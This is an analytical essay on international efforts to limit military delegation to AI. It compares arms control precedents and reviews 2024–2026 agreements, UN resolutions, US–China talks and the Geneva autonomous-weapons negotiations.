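Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They regard such treaties as fragile. Two agreements from 1972 suggest when a treaty without oversight can still succeed.

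In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other's ships in mock attacks, and warn each other of dangerous exercises. Officers met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see a gun pointing at his ship. Both sides also had little to gain from a collision. Serious incidents became rarer, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

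The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Other countries could not see the violation, and Soviet leaders thought the programme gave them an advantage.

Delegation resembles both cases. Both navies can see when a drone flies too close to a warship, and both want to avoid an accident. But a state can remove an approval step without its rivals seeing, and may gain an advantage by doing so. Rules modelled on the 1972 naval agreement could therefore govern how autonomous weapons behave near each other, but not whether a person or the software makes the decisions. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed such an agreement for autonomous systems. It might require drone swarms to keep a minimum distance apart and forbid them to practise attacks on each other.

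Such rules are confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Another is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, they also promised to notify each other at once of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems.

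A hotline would be too slow to prevent the opening exchange of a flash war, but the two governments could use it to agree to stop together ten minutes later. That would require both sides to take the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Notification also requires some trust. If a navy explained that its swarm had mistaken sunlight for a rocket, its rival might suspect an excuse. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes of attack records even before any treaty exists. The navy could then release its record, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it since the incident.

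The least demanding measure is for a state to limit delegation for its own safety. In the game described earlier, the more dangerous delegation was, the less a government needed to trust its rival. Evidence of accidents can therefore partly replace inspections, and rivals have reason to share it. Kritski and Almeida argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026) that fear of losing control could build support for limits, as fear of nuclear war did for arms control.

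But delegation can also appeal to a state that wants to look dangerous, as it did to players in RAND's war game. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more credible or effective. A state that delegated for this reason would want its rivals to know, so they would not need inspectors to find out, but they would have to give it a reason to stop.

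### Why threats of sabotage fit poorly

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter a race for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one state a decisive lead, for instance by attacking its computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime might need agreements on which capabilities are dangerous, and early promises not to hide projects, because rivals must be able to see what they are supposed to stop.

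A gradual transfer of decisions involves no such event. In the example of the ten reforms, officials held 51 per cent of decisions after the third reform and 41 per cent after the fourth. A rival that had threatened to act once officials lost their majority would have to tell from outside which of these two situations it faced. It would also have to persuade its own allies that the fourth reform justified sabotage when the first three had not.

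Sabotage also needs a suitable target. An attack on a large data centre might delay a new model by months, but the AI systems that make delegated decisions can run on ordinary computers in hundreds of offices and weapons. The most dangerous delegation may be in a missile warning system, and disabling that system would look like the start of a nuclear attack.

Smaller responses fit a gradual process better. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards tend to work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour. Two navies could share data about accidents as long as both handed over their attack records. If one withheld a record, the other could suspend the exchange for a month. If the accusation was mistaken, both sides would lose a month of data but keep the agreement.

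## What states have agreed so far

No treaty yet sets a specific limit on what armed forces may delegate to AI. Governments have instead issued declarations, passed resolutions and agreed to hold more talks. Leaders of the United States and China have both said that people should control the most serious military decisions, but neither country has accepted a binding limit.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it covers | Legal force |
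|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit texts, 2023 to 2026 | About 60 states at first, 35 in 2026 | Military AI in general | None |
| Biden and Xi's statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, but no recognised nuclear power | Nuclear command systems | Recommendation only |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | United States and China | Alerts about serious incidents | None known |
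| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and, by the American account, China | "Major" military actions | None known |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | The 128 parties to a weapons convention | Two more years of work on autonomous weapons | Sets no limit on weapons |

None of these provides for inspections. At most, they invite governments to volunteer information. Inspections would also be hard to arrange for a limit on delegation to AI.

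### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, so both almost certainly accepted it. The commitment is more impressive because China had broken off talks on nuclear risks only four months earlier, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

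The promise between the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The country in the missile case would still be keeping it, because its head of government formally decides whether to retaliate, even with only ninety seconds to do so and no independent source of information. France and Britain promise more broadly to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The American government used almost the same words in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so it accepted a narrower promise with China than its own stated policy. Under the broader wording, a warning centre where nobody could check the software would at least be open to challenge.

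A year later, the UN General Assembly went further with its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), which demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution listed shortened response times and automation bias among the dangers, so it addressed effective control as well as the formal right to decide. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions are only recommendations, despite the word "demands".

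The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents, who included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. The United States, Britain and France had already affirmed human control over launches, so they probably voted no because they did not want the Assembly to write rules for their nuclear forces.

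### Military AI at the United Nations and the REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible use. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

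The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The signatories, among them Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, training and clear chains of command. They would share information about national oversight only where security allowed. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

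Support fell even though the text was not binding and included no inspections. A government that expected to ignore the declaration would have lost little by signing it. The American and Chinese refusals suggest that both governments thought even a voluntary text might constrain them later, or that signing would hurt them politically at home.

The same two hosts introduced a resolution on military AI in the General Assembly in 2025, and said that 63 states had joined as sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript. The resolution's main new proposal was three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voting against.

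The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's new objection that the text could lead towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The measure was very mild, and three days of discussion could hardly create such control by themselves, but the delegation objected to where they might lead. One election was enough to reverse American support, a change Klare connects to President Trump's wish to win a race for dominance in AI.

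### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Talks between the United States and China went further in 2026 than these votes suggest. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, where he and Xi discussed AI and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views, treats the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

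Both governments described their aim as a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", but their accounts otherwise differed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) dealt mostly with trade. Davenport notes that the White House also claimed the two countries had agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but that the Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

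On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports that the US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This probably made the proposal easier to discuss, because China could accept the alerts without first winning a concession on chips. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

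The channel might help after a false alarm, if both sides agree that an error by a warning system or drone swarm counts as a serious incident and are willing to admit to one, but it does not limit delegation to AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

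Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him calling this one of the trip's major achievements, but he did not mention any document.

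The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an appeal by Xi rather than an agreement. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or a joint text. It is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. After the Lima summit, by contrast, two official accounts contained the same commitment.

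As treasury secretary, Bessent would also not normally announce a limit on military operations. He may well have described the conversation accurately, but a Chinese general would learn very little from Xinhua about what his government had promised. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could eventually put the understanding in writing.

### What "involved" and "major" would exclude

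In the interview, Bessent spoke of "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. His words would therefore apply to software that armies already use as well as to future machines far more capable than people. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use the term too, but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways: people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first covers every shot by a ship's automatic defences, which neither navy is likely to accept. The other two are more plausible limits, but they depend on what counts as major and what the person has to do.

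| Arrangement | Would the agreement exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Software orders nuclear retaliation with no person in the chain | Yes |
| The order goes out unless an officer cancels it within four minutes | Only if being involved means approving |
| A head of government approves the software's order in ninety seconds | No |
| Officers approve 1,000 targets a day from a list ranked by software | No |
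| A drone swarm fires on another swarm without approval | Probably not, unless a small clash counts as major |

The third version puts no limit on how many decisions software makes after a person has launched an operation. The American attack on Iran would have complied easily, because the president ordered it. Even the Soviet Perimeter system kept humans involved, though only a few officers in a bunker.

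The agreement also would not cover a flash war that began with one drone firing at another, because no government would call that shot a major operation. Rules on how drones behave near each other would address this danger better.

The understanding could still rule out the most dangerous form of delegation, if both governments really would refuse to let software start a nuclear or large conventional attack by itself. But leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves even without an agreement, as both superpowers did throughout the Cold War.

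Bessent said that this commitment had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of the decision to start a war, but not of the thousands of smaller decisions in which speed brings an advantage. Competition over the technology itself also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

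### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

While Bessent was describing the agreement on television, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding agreement. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties restrict particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. They have adopted five protocols, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which armies had not yet widely deployed.

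The convention's parties had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and UN secretary-general António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the convention's committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

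The most detailed account of what followed is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. The last sessions were closed, so part of his account relies on what delegates told others in the corridors. The table shows the main changes he describes.

| Date | Proposed task |
|---|---|
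| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed instead of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

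Diplomats who negotiate a protocol expect its rules to bind the states that accept it, while those who elaborate an instrument work out a text whose legal status remains open. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By Saturday morning the other delegations had removed both phrases.

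A group of government experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the text. The group will also recommend whether the text should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Any party can block either choice. If the experts produce a protocol in 2028, Russia and the United States could still refuse to join it.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That claim has some merit, because the experts were previously asked only to prepare a set of elements for a possible instrument and may now write the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the outcome as a glass half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states did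 not agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

The decision rule explains much of the outcome. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, and the convention has 128 parties. Under a two-thirds rule, those 98 could have started negotiations if all were parties and voted in favour, but under consensus a single state can block them. If ten military powers each had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of each other, the chance of all ten accepting it would be only about 11 per cent.

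### The reasons for and against a treaty

Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Those laws forbid indiscriminate attacks, whether a soldier or a computer carries them out, but they do not plainly require a person to make each decision to fire. A state could delegate all of these decisions to machines and still claim to comply if the results were lawful, so relying on existing law would do little to preserve human control.

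The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Its officials have argued for years that autonomy can make strikes more precise, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious argument where the software works. A voluntary norm would also be easier to revise as the technology changes, but easier to abandon in a war. The Associated Press explains both powers' resistance more simply, saying that countries developing these weapons want fewer restrictions.

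China has taken a position between these two and the treaty's supporters. It abstained in December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. In a 2022 paper for the convention, it said that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as having all of five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that its operators could switch off, and few armies want weapons they cannot stop. Neither Løvold nor Jurist names China among the states that blocked the stronger text in Geneva, but China had little need to object openly while Russia was doing so.

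Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war for people who judge each attack, not for software that selects targets. They also want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Activists say armed drones have so far struck targets independently in only a few cases, according to the Associated Press.

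Even a strong treaty might miss much of the problem. UN guidance, as Jurist summarises it, defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In Iran, American officers approved the targets that software helped to produce, and in Gaza, Israeli officers approved the names from Lavender, so neither system fits the definition. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Such rules could cover these systems, but only if the treaty specified how much time and information a person needs before an approval counts as control.

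### The gap on civil functions

Rival states have made almost no agreements about AI in civil administration or economic decisions. A government could keep every military promise described here while AI systems drafted its laws, awarded its contracts and decided its benefit claims. Xi's appeal for AI to remain under human control is broad enough to cover civil uses such as tax administration, but it does not oblige any state to act.

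The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to addressing this problem. It would require states that ratify it to oversee public authorities' use of AI, give people ways to challenge decisions, and try to prevent AI from undermining the separation of powers. The EU, Britain and the United States have signed, but China and Russia have not. The convention is meant to protect people from their own governments, and it sets no limit on the share of decisions a government may delegate to AI. It also excludes national defence, so a state could comply fully and still automate its armed forces.

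In 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China and Russia, adopted a recommendation under which AI should never replace ultimate human responsibility. The recommendation is not legally binding, and a minister who signs an AI's decisions without reading them remains responsible for them.

The gap exists partly because states have less to fear from each other's civil software. A faulty drone swarm can attack a neighbour's ship, while a faulty benefits system mostly harms the country's own residents. Governments also regard administration as a domestic matter, and few would let a rival examine it. Economic competition is a better subject for agreement, because two countries competing for the same investors might both gain from a common minimum standard. The EU's AI Act sets such a standard for member states, but they have a common parliament and courts,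 and the United States and China do not.

### Norms and incentives

Some analysts think that narrow declarations matter because they build norms, shared expectations that make certain conduct harder to defend. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the resolution on nuclear command created an important platform for dialogue even though no nuclear power voted for it. Some evidence supports the view that declarations build norms. The Assembly quoted Biden and Xi's sentence in the resolution and urged other governments to make similar declarations. Two years after Lima, a very different American administration said it had reached a similar understanding with China and extended it beyond nuclear weapons. Officials who oppose an automated launch system can now cite their president's statement.

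Others think that declarations do not change states' incentives. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. An earlier declaration proved to be weak protection. In January 2022 Russia joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It invaded Ukraine the next month and soon began making nuclear threats.

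A declaration changes nothing in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In the trust dilemma, a government holds back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too, and a believable promise could raise its confidence above that level. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who plans to break the promise also has a reason to make it, since that player also does better if the rival holds back.

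A promise is informative only if an honest government is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. Suppose 90 per cent of governments that mean to hold back would sign a declaration, as would 60 per cent of those that mean to delegate decisions to AI. A rival that was 60 per cent confident that a government would hold back should become about 69 per cent confident once it signs, which is just enough for the rival to hold back too. A rival that was 50 per cent confident would reach only 60 per cent and would still delegate. With these invented figures, declarations help governments that already nearly trusted each other.

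States may also abandon a binding prohibition when a dangerous rival stays outside it. Supporters of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines negotiated it outside the Geneva convention after consensus there had produced weaker rules. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same route. The mine treaty stigmatised the weapon and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, China or the United States would face similar pressure, probably sooner, because autonomous weapons improve much faster than mines.

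Incentives explain more of the record so far than norms do. States have agreed most easily that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaders want to keep anyway. They have failed to agree on conventional weapons, where delegating decisions to AI could win battles. Norms may still influence officials slightly, and a statement that is easy to repeat can last a long time. A more difficult step would reveal more about a government's intentions. For example, the United States and China could each publish how long their leaders would have to consider a nuclear warning and what evidence they would see that did not come from software.
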